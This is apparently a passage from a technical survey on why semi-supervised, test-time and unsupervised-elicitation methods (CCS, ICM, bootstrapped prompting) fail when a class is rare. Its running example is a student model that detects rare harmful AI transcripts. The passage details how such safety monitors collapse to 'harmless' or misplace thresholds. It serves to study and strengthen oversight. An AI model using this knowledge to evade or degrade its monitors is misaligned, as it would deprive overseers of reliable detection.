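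The gap can widen during training. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that examples from a large group cross a fixed cut-off sooner because the model gets more updates from that group. Once selected, those examples supply even more of the updates. Training on heavily distorted copies of images adds another source of bias. According to *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025), the distortion tends to hide the features that distinguish the classes, and a classifier with little evidence defaults to the common ones. Models that label individual pixels have the same under-selection problem. *CoVar* (2026) cites several studies in which confidence rules excluded correctly classified pixels of rare classes.

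### Measurements on unbalanced image data

The standard tests use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with images removed so that each class is smaller than the one before. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest.

Kim, Hur and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution Aligning Refinery of Pseudo-label for Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning*, used a dataset whose largest class was 150 times the size of its smallest. The largest class had 1,500 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled images, and the smallest had 10 and 20. They trained with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method with no correction for imbalance, and found a ratio of 1,046 in its pseudo-labels, about seven times the true ratio. If MixMatch had assigned 3,000 unlabelled images to the largest class, it would have assigned about 3 to the smallest instead of 20.

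They also compared several semi-supervised methods with a model trained on the labelled images alone, and found that adding unlabelled data often reduced accuracy on the small classes. All the models were trained on the same unbalanced labels, so the drop in accuracy must come from how the methods used the unlabelled data.

*CReST* (Wei, Sohn and colleagues, 2021) reports per-class results for FixMatch, a method that keeps only confident pseudo-labels, at an imbalance ratio of 100 with a tenth of the images labelled. Recall was 98.5% and 99.7% on the two largest classes but only 8.4% on the smallest. Precision on the two smallest classes was still around 98%, which is the pattern the cut-off calculation predicts.

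Wei and colleagues measured that precision on a balanced test set with 1,000 images per class. With recall of 8.4% and precision of 97.7%, the model correctly identified 84 of the smallest class's images and wrongly assigned about 2 of the 9,000 other images to that class. In the training data, the smallest class made up 0.4% of the images. If the false identifications came evenly from the other classes, precision at that share would be around 60%. Two errors are too few for a firm estimate, but high precision on a balanced test doesn't establish that nearly all the rare-class pseudo-labels used in training were correct.

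FixMatch still behaves this way in recent experiments. Akiba, Matsuo and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Label Proportion Prior for Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning*, found that it predicted the largest class too often and the smallest ones too rarely. They varied the imbalance while always keeping nine labelled images in the smallest class:

| Imbalance ratio | Labelled images in largest class | FixMatch accuracy |
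|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 80.8% |
| 20 | 180 | 78.2% |
| 50 | 450 | 74.5% |
| 100 | 900 | 71.1% |

Accuracy fell by almost ten points even though the number of labelled images rose at every step. The accuracies are averages over five runs, and the differences between them are many times larger than the variation between runs.

Some of this bias is unrelated to confidence losses. In *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning*, Ben Baruch, Biham and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. They used ordinary supervised training on true labels, with no pseudo-labels. Each model was trained on ten frequent and ten rare classes at a time, with as few as one to five images per rare class. Accuracy on the frequent classes rose to nearly 100% within the first pass through the data. Accuracy on the rare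 classes fell below the same model's accuracy before fine-tuning, and it fell further when the rare classes had fewer images or looked more like a frequent class.

The models had retained at least some knowledge of the rare classes. On a set of bird photographs, recall on the rare species was 40.8% when the test prompt matched the training prompt, and 59.5% with the best of the other prompts, which described the species in different words. Choosing the best prompt after seeing the results inflates the second figure, but a model that had lost the knowledge couldn't have recovered it so easily from new wording.

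A student trained on accurate, mostly negative labels could therefore be biased towards "harmless" before it produces its first pseudo-label. The confidence loss then adds to that bias. In the running example, the supervisor happens to raise many false alarms, which would offset some of the initial bias.

### Language models that train on their own answers

A similar loop is now common in training language models to reason. The model answers a question several times, its most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, and reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that match it. This often improves accuracy at first, but with long training the model can end up giving the same answer to every problem. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, cites this outcome from *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025).

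Ding's explanation is close to the story of the constant b. Imagine N problems with two possible answers each, plus and minus. The log-odds for each problem are the sum of a part specific to that problem and a shared part, λv, that moves all the answers together. With three attempts per problem, the average push on a problem's log-odds is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of answering plus. This is the entropy push with 2p − 1 in place of the log-odds, and it too always points away from 0.5. Each problem-specific part receives only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared part collects signal from every problem. With more problems, the individual answers take longer to settle, and a small shared tilt has more time to grow.

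In Ding's simulations, collapse set in once λ² · N · G passed about 2.6, where λ is the coupling, N is the number of problems, and G is larger when the model starts out less confident. G is about 0.51 for problems that begin with a 62% preference for one answer. With an illustrative λ of 0.1, collapse then begins at roughly 500 problems, and halving λ quadruples that number. If every problem starts with a preference above about 79%, the simplified model never collapses.

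Ding also trained a small Transformer (the type of network behind language models). Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism. The evidence for the formula is weaker, because predictions made from the network's initial state ranked the runs by risk but were right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse.

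In Ding's basic model, half of the problems lean each way at the start, so any imbalance has to come from random noise. But a detector for rare harm starts with nearly all of its predictions below 0.5, so the shared push is towards "harmless" from the first update.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) reports a result close to class collapse in a real language model. The model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on 64 ten-option questions and answered each with a single letter. The questions shared the trained parameters, and the model settled on the same letter for most of them. A similar model that wrote out full solutions to mathematics problems collapsed differently. Without a term to encourage variety, between 66% and 79% of the problems that started out undecided ended with at least 95% of attempts giving one answer, but that answer could differ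 between problems. The average accuracy of a single attempt rose from 35% to 48%, even though half of the problems started with a wrong majority answer.

The number of possible answers seems to matter a lot. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the same competition mathematics questions in two formats. Accuracy improved steadily when the model wrote its own answers, but when it chose from four options, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Their explanation is that wrong free-form answers are scattered, so few match a wrong majority and earn a reward, while wrong choices among four options often coincide. Harm detection with only two classes lacks this protection, because all wrong answers to a question are the same.

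The similarity is only partial, because these models had no weak supervisor to counteract the collapse, and they learned from rewards for sampled answers rather than from a loss on predicted probabilities. The letter experiment also had no equivalent of a rare class, so there is no reason to expect the models to settle on the letter that is most often correct. A model that answers every question with the same letter loses accuracy, which makes the failure easy to see, whereas a student in the running example that collapses to "harmless" is still more accurate than its supervisor.

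## Balance terms and the share each one assumes

A student can satisfy a confidence loss by putting every transcript in one class. A balance term prevents this by controlling how many transcripts go into each class, which requires a target share. Some methods take the target from the user or from labelled examples. Others build it into the formula, almost always as an equal share for every class.

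### Shares that come from the user or the labels

The transductive support vector machine fixes the number of positives outright. An ordinary support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Joachims (1999), in *Transductive Inference for Text Classification Using Support Vector Machines*, extended the method to unlabelled documents by searching for labels that leave a wide gap around those documents too. An unconstrained search can do this by putting all of them on one side, far from the boundary, so the algorithm takes the number of positives as an input. A classifier trained on the labelled documents ranks the unlabelled ones, and the algorithm labels that number of top-ranked documents positive. It then swaps the labels of one positive and one negative document whenever this reduces the loss, which leaves the count unchanged.

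By default, Joachims's software copies the share of positives from the labelled examples. With the supervisor's labels from the running example, it would mark 5.65% of any new transcripts as harmful. If an expert had instead labelled 100 random transcripts correctly, there would be a 37% chance that none was harmful, in which case the default share would be zero.

Mann and McCallum (2007) used a penalty instead of a fixed count, and called the method expectation regularization. If m is the student's average prediction on unlabelled data and q is the share that the user expects, the penalty is

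q log(q/m) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − m))

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when m equals q. With q = 1%, it is 0.64 when the average prediction is one half, and it grows without limit as the average approaches zero, which rules out a complete collapse. However, because the term controls only the average, a student that predicts 1% for every transcript gets no penalty. The student still has to learn from labels which transcripts are harmful.

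Distribution alignment corrects the pseudo-labels directly. Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *ReMixMatch*, added it to MixMatch, the semi-supervised method that exaggerated class imbalance in the experiments of Kim and colleagues. Before using a prediction as a training target, ReMixMatch multiplies the probability of each class by the ratio of that class's assumed share to its average prediction, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With two classes:

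target = f · (q/m) / [ f · (q/m) + (1 − f) · (1 − q)/(1 − m) ]

Berthelot and colleagues averaged the predictions over the last 128 batches to get m, and took q from the labelled examples. The formula multiplies the odds of every transcript by the same number, so it raises or lowers all the targets together without changing their order.

The source of the labelled examples therefore strongly affects the target. Suppose the student's predictions average 1%, which is correct, and the student gives one transcript a 10% chance of being harmful. If 1% of the labelled examples are positive, the target stays at 10%. It rises to 40% with the supervisor's share of 5.65%, and to 92% with a deliberately balanced labelled set.

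### Equal shares in the formula

Information maximization needs no share from the user. It trains the student to minimize

loss = mean of H(f(x)) − H(mean of f(x))

The first term is the entropy penalty of Grandvalet and Bengio, which is low when each prediction is confident. The second is the entropy of the average prediction, which is high when the student uses all the classes. The loss is the first term minus the second, which equals the negative of the information the predictions carry about the inputs. If the student puts every input in one class, its predictions carry no information and the loss is zero, the worst possible value.

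Bridle and colleagues proposed the objective in the early 1990s and, according to Berthelot and colleagues, called a model "fair" if it predicts every class equally often. Gomes, Krause and Perona used the objective in *Discriminative Clustering by Regularized Information Maximization* (2010) to find classes in unlabelled data, adding a penalty on complicated classifiers. Their framework can also accept prior assumptions about class sizes. In the standard version, though, the entropy of the average prediction equals a constant minus its KL divergence from equal shares, so maximizing the entropy penalizes any departure from equality.

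The table shows the size of this preference by giving the score (the loss with its sign reversed) for four ways of dividing the 10,000 transcripts. Scores are in nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms.

| Division | Mean entropy | Entropy of the mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% harmful, correct and fully confident | 0 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
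| Two equal halves, each prediction two-thirds sure | 0.637 | 0.693 | 0.057 |
| Two equal halves, fully confident | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

On the information term, a student that detects harm perfectly scores 0.056, while one that confidently divides the transcripts into halves scores 0.693, even if the halves differ only in whether the session was longer than the median. A student that is only two-thirds sure which half each transcript belongs to still scores slightly higher than the perfect detector. Weak labels can counteract this effect, but the information term itself gives a higher score for any even division the student can represent than for detecting the rare harmful class.

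Clustering methods often turn the same preference into a rule. In *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) trained an image model without human labels. They alternated between training the model to predict the current labels and reassigning the labels to fit its predictions. With N images and K labels, each label must go to exactly N/K images. They found such assignments quickly with the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which repeatedly rescales the table of predicted probabilities until all images have equal total weight and all labels do too. With two labels, the exact solution gives one label to the half of the images that the model ranks highest, which is the half-batch threshold applied to a whole dataset.

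Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020) introduced SwAV in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*. SwAV assigns images to clusters during training and trains the model to predict the cluster of one distorted copy of an image from another copy. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild* (2021) applied SwAV to images that nobody had selected or balanced. It kept SwAV's equal split of images between clusters to avoid solutions that put every image in the same cluster.

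| Method | Assumed share | Source of the share | In the running example | Constraint or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transductive support vector machine (Joachims) | Any | User, or labelled examples by default | 5.65% by default | Hard constraint |
| Expectation regularization (Mann and McCallum) | Any | User's prior knowledge or labelled examples | Whatever the user supplies | Penalty |
| Distribution alignment (Berthelot and colleagues) | Share in the labelled examples | Labelled examples | 5.65% | Neither: it rescales the targets |
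| Information maximization (Gomes and colleagues) | Equal, in the standard version | The formula | 50% | Penalty |
| Self-labelling (Asano and colleagues) and SwAV (Caron and colleagues) | Equal | The formula | 50%, with two clusters | Hard constraint |

### What an equal share is good for

Assuming equal shares requires no data, which helps when there are no labels to estimate better shares from. The assumption is also correct for deliberately balanced datasets, and it prevents collapse, with large gains in some experiments.

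Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, measured those gains with SHOT, which takes a model trained on one kind of image, such as product photographs, and adapts it without labels to another, such as drawings. The table shows accuracy before adaptation, with the entropy penalty alone, and with the full information-maximization loss.

| Dataset | No adaptation | Entropy penalty alone | With the balance term |
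|---|---|---|---|
| Office (31 classes) | 79.3% | 83.5% | 87.3% |
| Office-Home (65 classes) | 60.2% | 55.5% | 70.5% |
| VisDA-C (12 classes) | 46.6% | 63.3% | 80.4% |

On Office-Home, the entropy penalty alone lowered performance by almost five points, but combining it with the balance term raised performance by ten.

Liang and colleagues nevertheless removed the balance term in one set of experiments, where the new images came from only 25 of the 65 classes that the model had learned. They considered the term unsuitable there because it encourages a uniform distribution of labels. Without it, the entropy penalty raised accuracy from 62.8% to 76.8%. The penalty tends to concentrate predictions on fewer classes, which is usually a problem but may have helped here because 40 of the classes were absent. Most small batches in the running example also lack a class, because they contain no harmful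 transcripts.

### Tests that broke the assumption

Asano and colleagues tested whether their equal-sized clusters required equal-sized classes, and concluded that they did not. They removed a tenth of the images from one class of CIFAR-10, a fifth from the next, and so on. A simple classifier trained on the resulting features scored 77.2% on the normal test set, down from 79.8% with all the images. A network trained on true labels fell slightly more, from 90.2% to 86.8%.

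But their model had 128 clusters for only ten classes. A common class could fill many clusters and a rare one only a few, so the clusters could be equal in size even if the classes were not. With 10,000 transcripts, each of 128 clusters would hold about 78, and the 100 harmful ones could fill one cluster and part of another. A detector with only two clusters would have to put 5,000 transcripts in each, so it could not separate the 100 harmful ones from the rest.

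Three years later, Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) put the equal-share assumption to a harder test in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*. They studied image models that learn from unlabelled pictures by giving similar outputs to distorted copies of the same picture. They proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, several of these methods are variants of K-means, a clustering algorithm that works best when clusters are about the same size. SwAV strictly enforces equal sizes, while MSN rewards the entropy of the average prediction. They also found the same preference for equal sizes in the formulas of VICReg and SimCLR, which have no explicit clusters.

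They then trained models on ImageNet, a roughly balanced collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and changed only which images appeared together in a batch. Each batch drew equally on 960 classes in one version and on two in the other, or eight for SimCLR, which uses larger batches. In both versions, every image was equally likely to appear. The batches with fewer classes reduced later accuracy on ImageNet by 17.7 points for MSN and VICReg and by 11.2 for SimCLR. Two methods without a balancing term, data2vec and MAE, lost 0.8 and 0.1 points. Imbalance within batches can therefore reduce a method's accuracy even when the whole dataset is balanced.

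In a smaller experiment, Assran and colleagues put a handwritten digit in the corner of grey photographs and made some digits more common than others. The model recorded which digit was present when the balance term assumed the digits' true shares, and images it treated as similar had the same digit, but it discarded the digit when the term assumed equal shares. The shares followed a power law with exponent 0.5, so the most common of the ten digits was only about three times as frequent as the rarest. This imbalance is mild compared with the running example, where harmless transcripts outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. The evidence is pictures of the nearest matches rather than a measured error rate, but it agrees with the calculation of 0.693 against 0.056.

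Using the right shares also helped on real data, though by less. On iNaturalist 2018, a naturally unbalanced collection of plant and animal photographs, replacing equal shares with the true ones raised accuracy from 29.1% to 32.1%. A generic long-tailed distribution, which needs no exact knowledge of the classes, raised it to 30.1%. When Assran and colleagues used the same long-tailed assumption to train on balanced ImageNet, accuracy on the iNaturalist task fell from 41.9% to 22.0%. Wrongly assuming unequal shares can therefore reduce accuracy far more than wrongly assuming equal ones, so replacing the equal assumption requires good evidence for the new shares.

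In few-shot learning, a model sees a handful of labelled images from new classes and must classify a batch of unlabelled ones. The usual benchmark has five classes and 75 unlabelled images, exactly 15 per class. Some methods classify the whole batch jointly and exploit the equal class sizes. Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022) removed this balance in *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning* by drawing the class shares at random. Each class still had 15 images on average, but with a standard deviation of about 9.

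The results below are for a standard collection of small photographs, with either one or five labelled images per class. SimpleShot classifies each image separately, so the class shares in the batch do not affect it. PT-MAP uses the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm to force equal class shares, and TIM uses the information-maximization penalty.

| Method | One label, equal classes | One label, random shares | Five labels, equal classes | Five labels, random shares |
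|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleShot | 63.0% | 63.0% | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| PT-MAP | 76.9% | 60.1% | 85.3% | 67.1% |
| TIM | 71.8% | 67.3% | 83.9% | 79.8% |

With one label, PT-MAP beats SimpleShot by 14 points when the classes are equal but trails it by three when their shares are random. Much of PT-MAP's advantage therefore came from the benchmark's classes being equal, which a real user would not know about their own data.

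TIM appears much more robust, but the comparison favors it because Veilleux and colleagues retuned the weight of its balance term on unbalanced tasks. With the original weight, TIM lost up to 20 points, and removing the term was even worse. The practical advantage of a penalty over a hard constraint is that users can reduce its weight.

The effect of a balance term depends heavily on its weight, λ. Suppose a student cannot tell transcripts apart, so it gives them all the same probability m. It trains on correct labels, and the loss subtracts λ times the entropy of the average prediction. The student's prediction settles at about 23% instead of 1% when λ = 1, and at 1.7% when λ = 0.1. If the loss also includes the entropy penalty on individual predictions, the two entropy terms add up to (1 − λ)H(m). For any λ below 1, this sum falls as m moves towards 0 or 1, so only the labels keep m from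 collapsing to 0 or 1.

Veilleux and colleagues also replaced the usual entropy with a generalized version that penalizes moderate imbalance less. This raised the accuracy of TIM with random shares from 79.8% to 82.5% with five labels, but barely changed it with one. They acknowledged that the new term still favours equal classes. One version, 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, is 0.5 for an even split and 0.02 for the correct division of the running example. The change suits batches with moderately uneven classes, but there is little reason to expect it to help a class with a share of 1%.

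*Towards Practical Few-Shot Query Sets* (2022) later relaxed another of the benchmarks' assumptions, that the unlabelled batch contains exactly the classes in the labelled examples. Some of those classes may be missing from the batch.

### Models that keep training after deployment

The same problem arises in test-time adaptation, where a model keeps training on the unlabelled data it receives in use. Many of these methods minimize entropy. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes two shortcuts that can result: the model can inflate all its outputs, which makes its predictions look more confident, or shift every prediction towards one dominant class.

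Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, traced the second shortcut to a bias that exists before adaptation starts. They trained a tumour detector on tissue images from one hospital and adapted it to others, where stains and scanners differ. About half of the images at each new hospital showed tumours:

| New hospital | True share of tumours | Predicted before adaptation | Predicted after entropy minimization |
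|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Hospital 5 | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |

Entropy minimization corrected most of a mild bias at Hospital 4 but turned a severe bias into a complete collapse at Hospital 5. Collapse can therefore happen even when no class is rare, because a change in the appearance of the data can cause the model to predict a common class too rarely.

Their remedy divides each example's entropy loss by the share of recent predictions in the same class, so that every predicted class has equal influence. On four medical datasets, this raised average accuracy by 4.2 points with one type of network and 2.6 with another, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 for plain entropy minimization. In the tumour data, the classes were equally common, as this weighting assumes. The accuracy measure also gave each class the same weight, so it would not reflect the harm from many false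 alarms about a rare class.

When harm is rare, the same remedy would weight a few transcripts very heavily. The calibrated student in the running example labels only 15 of the 10,000 transcripts harmful. Those 15 together would have as much influence as the other 9,985, so each would count about 666 times as much as each of the others.

Nielen and colleagues also tested streams in which one class at a time dominated each batch. They used distorted ImageNet pictures and two averaging periods for the predicted shares, roughly 10 and 100 batches. These are the accuracies for a vision transformer, a common type of image model:

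| Method | Well-mixed stream | One class dominates each batch |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| Plain entropy minimization | 51.9% | 53.0% |
| Balanced, short average | 64.4% | 42.2% |
| Balanced, long average | 64.9% | 56.2% |

With the short average, balancing lost nearly all its benefit on the uneven stream and did worse than plain entropy minimization. The longer average recovered much of that loss because the classes even out over the whole ImageNet stream. But harmful and harmless transcripts do not even out, however long the average. Results on uneven streams also depend heavily on the network. ROID, an earlier method that gives more weight to unusual predictions, reached 86.4% with the vision transformer and 2.7% with an older design.

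Similar problems arise when a model classifies individual pixels. According to *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026), the more common class can dominate the combined update and pull pixels of the rarer class along with it. The paper proposes corrective targets balanced between the two classes. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) instead trains only on low-entropy examples and adds penalties on the model's internal features. Such filtering puts rare classes at a disadvantage, as confidence cut-offs in semi-supervised learning showed.

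A system can avoid choosing a share by detecting collapse and undoing it. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) describes a system that stores one input for each class the model has predicted. It later classifies these inputs again and restores the model's original weights if the predictions have become concentrated on a few classes. This check does not directly use the class frequencies of the incoming data, so a stream that is 99% harmless need not trigger a reset. A harm detector could store one transcript it had labeled harmful and one it had labeled harmless, and reset if it later gave both the same label. This would catch a complete collapse, but not a student that still separated the two stored transcripts while flagging ten times too many of the others.

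## Balance assumptions when there are no labels at all

Some tasks are so hard to judge that even a weak supervisor's labels may be worthless. Unsupervised elicitation instead tries to get true/false judgements out of a language model using only unlabelled statements. It assumes that the model already represents which statements are true. With no labels to counteract it, collapse into one class is always a risk. The main methods avoid it partly by assuming that the classes are balanced, but this assumption is easy to miss because it rarely appears as a number.

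### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) a year before the weak-to-strong experiments. CCS turns each yes-no question into a pair of statements, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The language model reads both, and CCS records its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, to estimate the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the "Yes" and "No" statements are true. The loss for each question is

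loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term rewards consistency. Exactly one of the two statements should be true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. The second term rewards confidence. Without it, the probe could give 0.5 to everything, and without the consistency term it could give 0 to everything. A probe that gives 0.5 to both statements has a loss of 0.25, while one that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01.

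But a probe that answers "Yes" to every question, with p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0, has a loss of zero. It is also easy to find, because it only has to detect the last word. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average activation of the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement's activation, and do the same for the "No" statements. They present this step as a way to remove the effect of the word itself.

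The subtraction also acts as a balance term. It makes a linear probe's average score the same over the "Yes" statements as over the "No" statements. CCS answers "Yes" when a question's "Yes" statement scores higher than its "No" statement. The difference between the two scores averages zero over the training questions, so CCS cannot answer "Yes" to all of them.

### How subtracting the mean can erase the truth

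Suppose the model's activations have a direction along which every true statement has a value of +1 and every false one has a value of −1. The table shows what remains of this signal in the "Yes" statements after the subtraction. The "No" statements have the opposite values.

| Share of questions whose answer is "Yes" | Mean subtracted | Remaining signal if "Yes" is right | Remaining signal if "No" is right |
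|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 1% | −0.98 | +1.98 | −0.02 |
| 0% | −1 | (none) | 0 |

If every question has the same answer, all the "Yes" statements have the same truth value. The average then contains the whole truth signal, so subtracting it leaves nothing to learn from.

At 1%, the two groups are still 2 apart, so a probe pointing in the right direction would rank them as well as before. But the training loss does little to favor that direction. Weights that would give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on balanced data would give about 0.51 and 0.49 on 99% of the questions, for a loss of 0.24. Reaching 0.9 and 0.1 on those questions would take weights 50 times as large. A probe using any other feature that differs within pairs and splits the questions evenly could reach a low loss much sooner.

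A simpler alternative, also from Burns and colleagues, uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. The variance due to truth is proportional to π(1 − π), so at a prevalence of 1% it is 4% of its value on balanced data. PCA could then easily pick out a competing feature that would be far too weak to be picked on balanced data.

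Even a probe with the right direction would have a bad threshold. Suppose each question is whether one of the 10,000 transcripts in the running example is harmful, and the probe recovers the student's suspicion scores exactly. Those scores average 0.02, so the subtraction puts the boundary between "Yes" and "No" at 0.02. The probe would flag about half of the transcripts, much as the half-batch threshold does.

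The loss also doesn't determine which side of the boundary means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities against the true labels and reported the better one. They also described a way to identify the true side without labels, in principle. If two statements fall on opposite sides, joining them with "and" should give a false statement, and joining them with "or" should give a true one. When harm is rare, the harmful side might be identifiable by its smaller size, but not if the method splits the data roughly in half.

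The CCS experiments could not reveal these problems because all ten datasets had balanced labels. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on true labels. Direct questioning also used the balance, through a threshold that made exactly half of the answers positive, and this raised its accuracy by about five points. On these benchmarks, knowing the class shares therefore improved accuracy about as much as switching from direct questioning to CCS.

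Even after the effect of "Yes" and "No" is removed, the next most prominent difference may be something other than truth, as Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. To address this, they group similar pairs into clusters and subtract the averages within each cluster. This could weaken distracting features, but it requires both truth values in every cluster. If harmful transcripts formed a cluster of their own, the subtraction would remove the signal the probe needs.

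### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a whole set of labels that make sense together. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives each candidate set a score:

score = α · (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

ICM measures mutual predictability by summing the log-probabilities that the language model gives to each example's label when shown all the other labelled examples. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, which helps it recover from poor early choices.

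Wen and colleagues recognized that giving every example the same label also makes the labels highly predictable. They rely on logical rules to exclude this solution, and the rules say different things about class shares:

| Data | Rule | Effect on the share of "true" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (pairs of chatbot responses) | "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A" | Exactly half |
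| Blog posts (which of two authors is male) | The same rule | Exactly half |
| GSM8K (solutions to school maths problems) | Two different answers to a problem cannot both be right | At most one answer per problem, possibly none |

For the comparisons, the rule is effectively a hard balance constraint. This constraint is correct because one order of each pair must be right and the other wrong. The maths rule sets only an upper limit, so labelling every solution wrong is consistent with it.

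The penalty for contradictions may not be enough to prevent uniform labels. Suppose the model gives each label a probability of 0.8 when all the labels are correct, but 0.99 when they are all "false". With α at its usual starting value of 50, labeling every statement "false" earns about 10.7 more points per statement for predictability than labeling them correctly. If the statements come in contradictory pairs, the penalty is only 1 point per statement. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score left many inconsistencies, so ICM also repairs contradictions directly by choosing the best-scoring consistent combination of labels.

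Without the consistency rules, the labels almost always collapsed into one class on Alpaca but rarely on TruthfulQA, a set of answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA rule also has a flaw. According to Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, it groups the answers to each question by their true labels, so one obvious answer can reveal the labels of the others.

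With the rules in place, ICM reached 77.0% on the maths solutions and 90.9% on TruthfulQA, nearly matching the 78.1% and 92.0% from training on true labels. CCS reached 67% and 63%. However, Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's stability. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples.

It is hard to see which rule could serve the same purpose for single transcripts, because one harmful transcript does not contradict another. If ICM labeled the claims "this transcript is harmful" and "this transcript is harmless" for each transcript, exactly half of the claims would be true, but calling every transcript harmless would still satisfy the rule that one claim in each pair is true. Asking which of two transcripts is more harmful would restore the balance, but at a prevalence of 1%, about 98% of random pairs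 contain two harmless transcripts, so their labels would have to depend on something other than harm.

### Bootstrapped few-shot prompting

To find out which parts of ICM were responsible for its success, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a method that needs much less compute. Their bootstrapping method starts with a language model's predictions from a prompt without examples. It puts eight of those predictions into few-shot prompts, where they serve as labelled examples for the model to read before it labels new data. It then uses the new predictions in longer prompts, with up to 128 examples.

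This method explicitly assumes balanced classes by labeling half of the examples in each prompt "true" and half "false". A variant keeps only the 64 most confident "true" predictions and the 64 most confident "false" ones from every 512 examples. If "true" meant "harmful" and 1% of transcripts were harmful, 512 random transcripts would contain about five harmful ones, so about 59 of the 64 "harmful" examples would have to be mislabeled.

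Wrong examples may do less damage than this figure suggests. Random labels, half of each kind, recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt without examples and one with many correct examples. The examples evidently convey the format and subject of the task even when their labels are uninformative. On the maths solutions, though, random labels levelled off at about 61% accuracy, while correct ones reached about 68%.

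Combining bootstrapping with logical consistency recovered between 83% and 100% of the gap. Here too the conditions were favourable, because the training sets were approximately balanced and the maths test set had exactly one right and one wrong solution per problem. When the team fine-tuned models on about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000 and generated new labels during training, accuracy in some runs fell to between 50% and 55%. A model that gave every example the same label would score about the same on balanced data, but the team did not report whether this was the cause.

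### Training on unequal shares

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of class imbalance by changing the class shares in the unlabelled training data and measuring AUROC on held-out examples. They compared CCS, PCA, bootstrapped prompting and several combinations of probes, using Meta's Llama 3.1 language models with 8 billion parameters and, for one task, also 70 billion.

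The first task was to rank correct maths solutions above incorrect ones, after training on data in which the share of correct solutions varied from 0% to 100%. The second was to rank safe command sequences above malicious ones, after training on data that was 50%, 99% or 100% safe. The full collection had 3,438 sequences, about two thirds of them safe. No task appeared in both the training and the test data. If the 99% version used every safe training sequence, it would have contained only about 19 malicious ones.

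When 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, no unsupervised method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The best alternative trained a probe only on an easy task with true labels, deciding whether one number is larger than another, and then applied it to the unlabelled sequences. This probe reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one, below the 0.75 that CCS achieved with the smaller model on balanced data.

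If the scores followed bell curves like those in the running example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.87 would catch about 48% of malicious sequences at a false-positive rate of 5%, while one with an AUROC of 0.75 would catch about 24%.

Imbalance explains only part of the poor results. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that performance on the sequences was already low with balanced data, and often fell further without balance. The paper attributes this to prominent features unrelated to safety, such as length. Since the safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, a probe that learned to detect length would have ranked them close to chance.

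### The surprise in the maths results

Training only on correct maths solutions made CCS and PCA significantly worse, as the calculation above predicts. But when trained only on incorrect solutions, both methods did about as well as with balanced data, or better. Canavan and colleagues called this surprising, because subtracting the means should remove the truth signal in either case.

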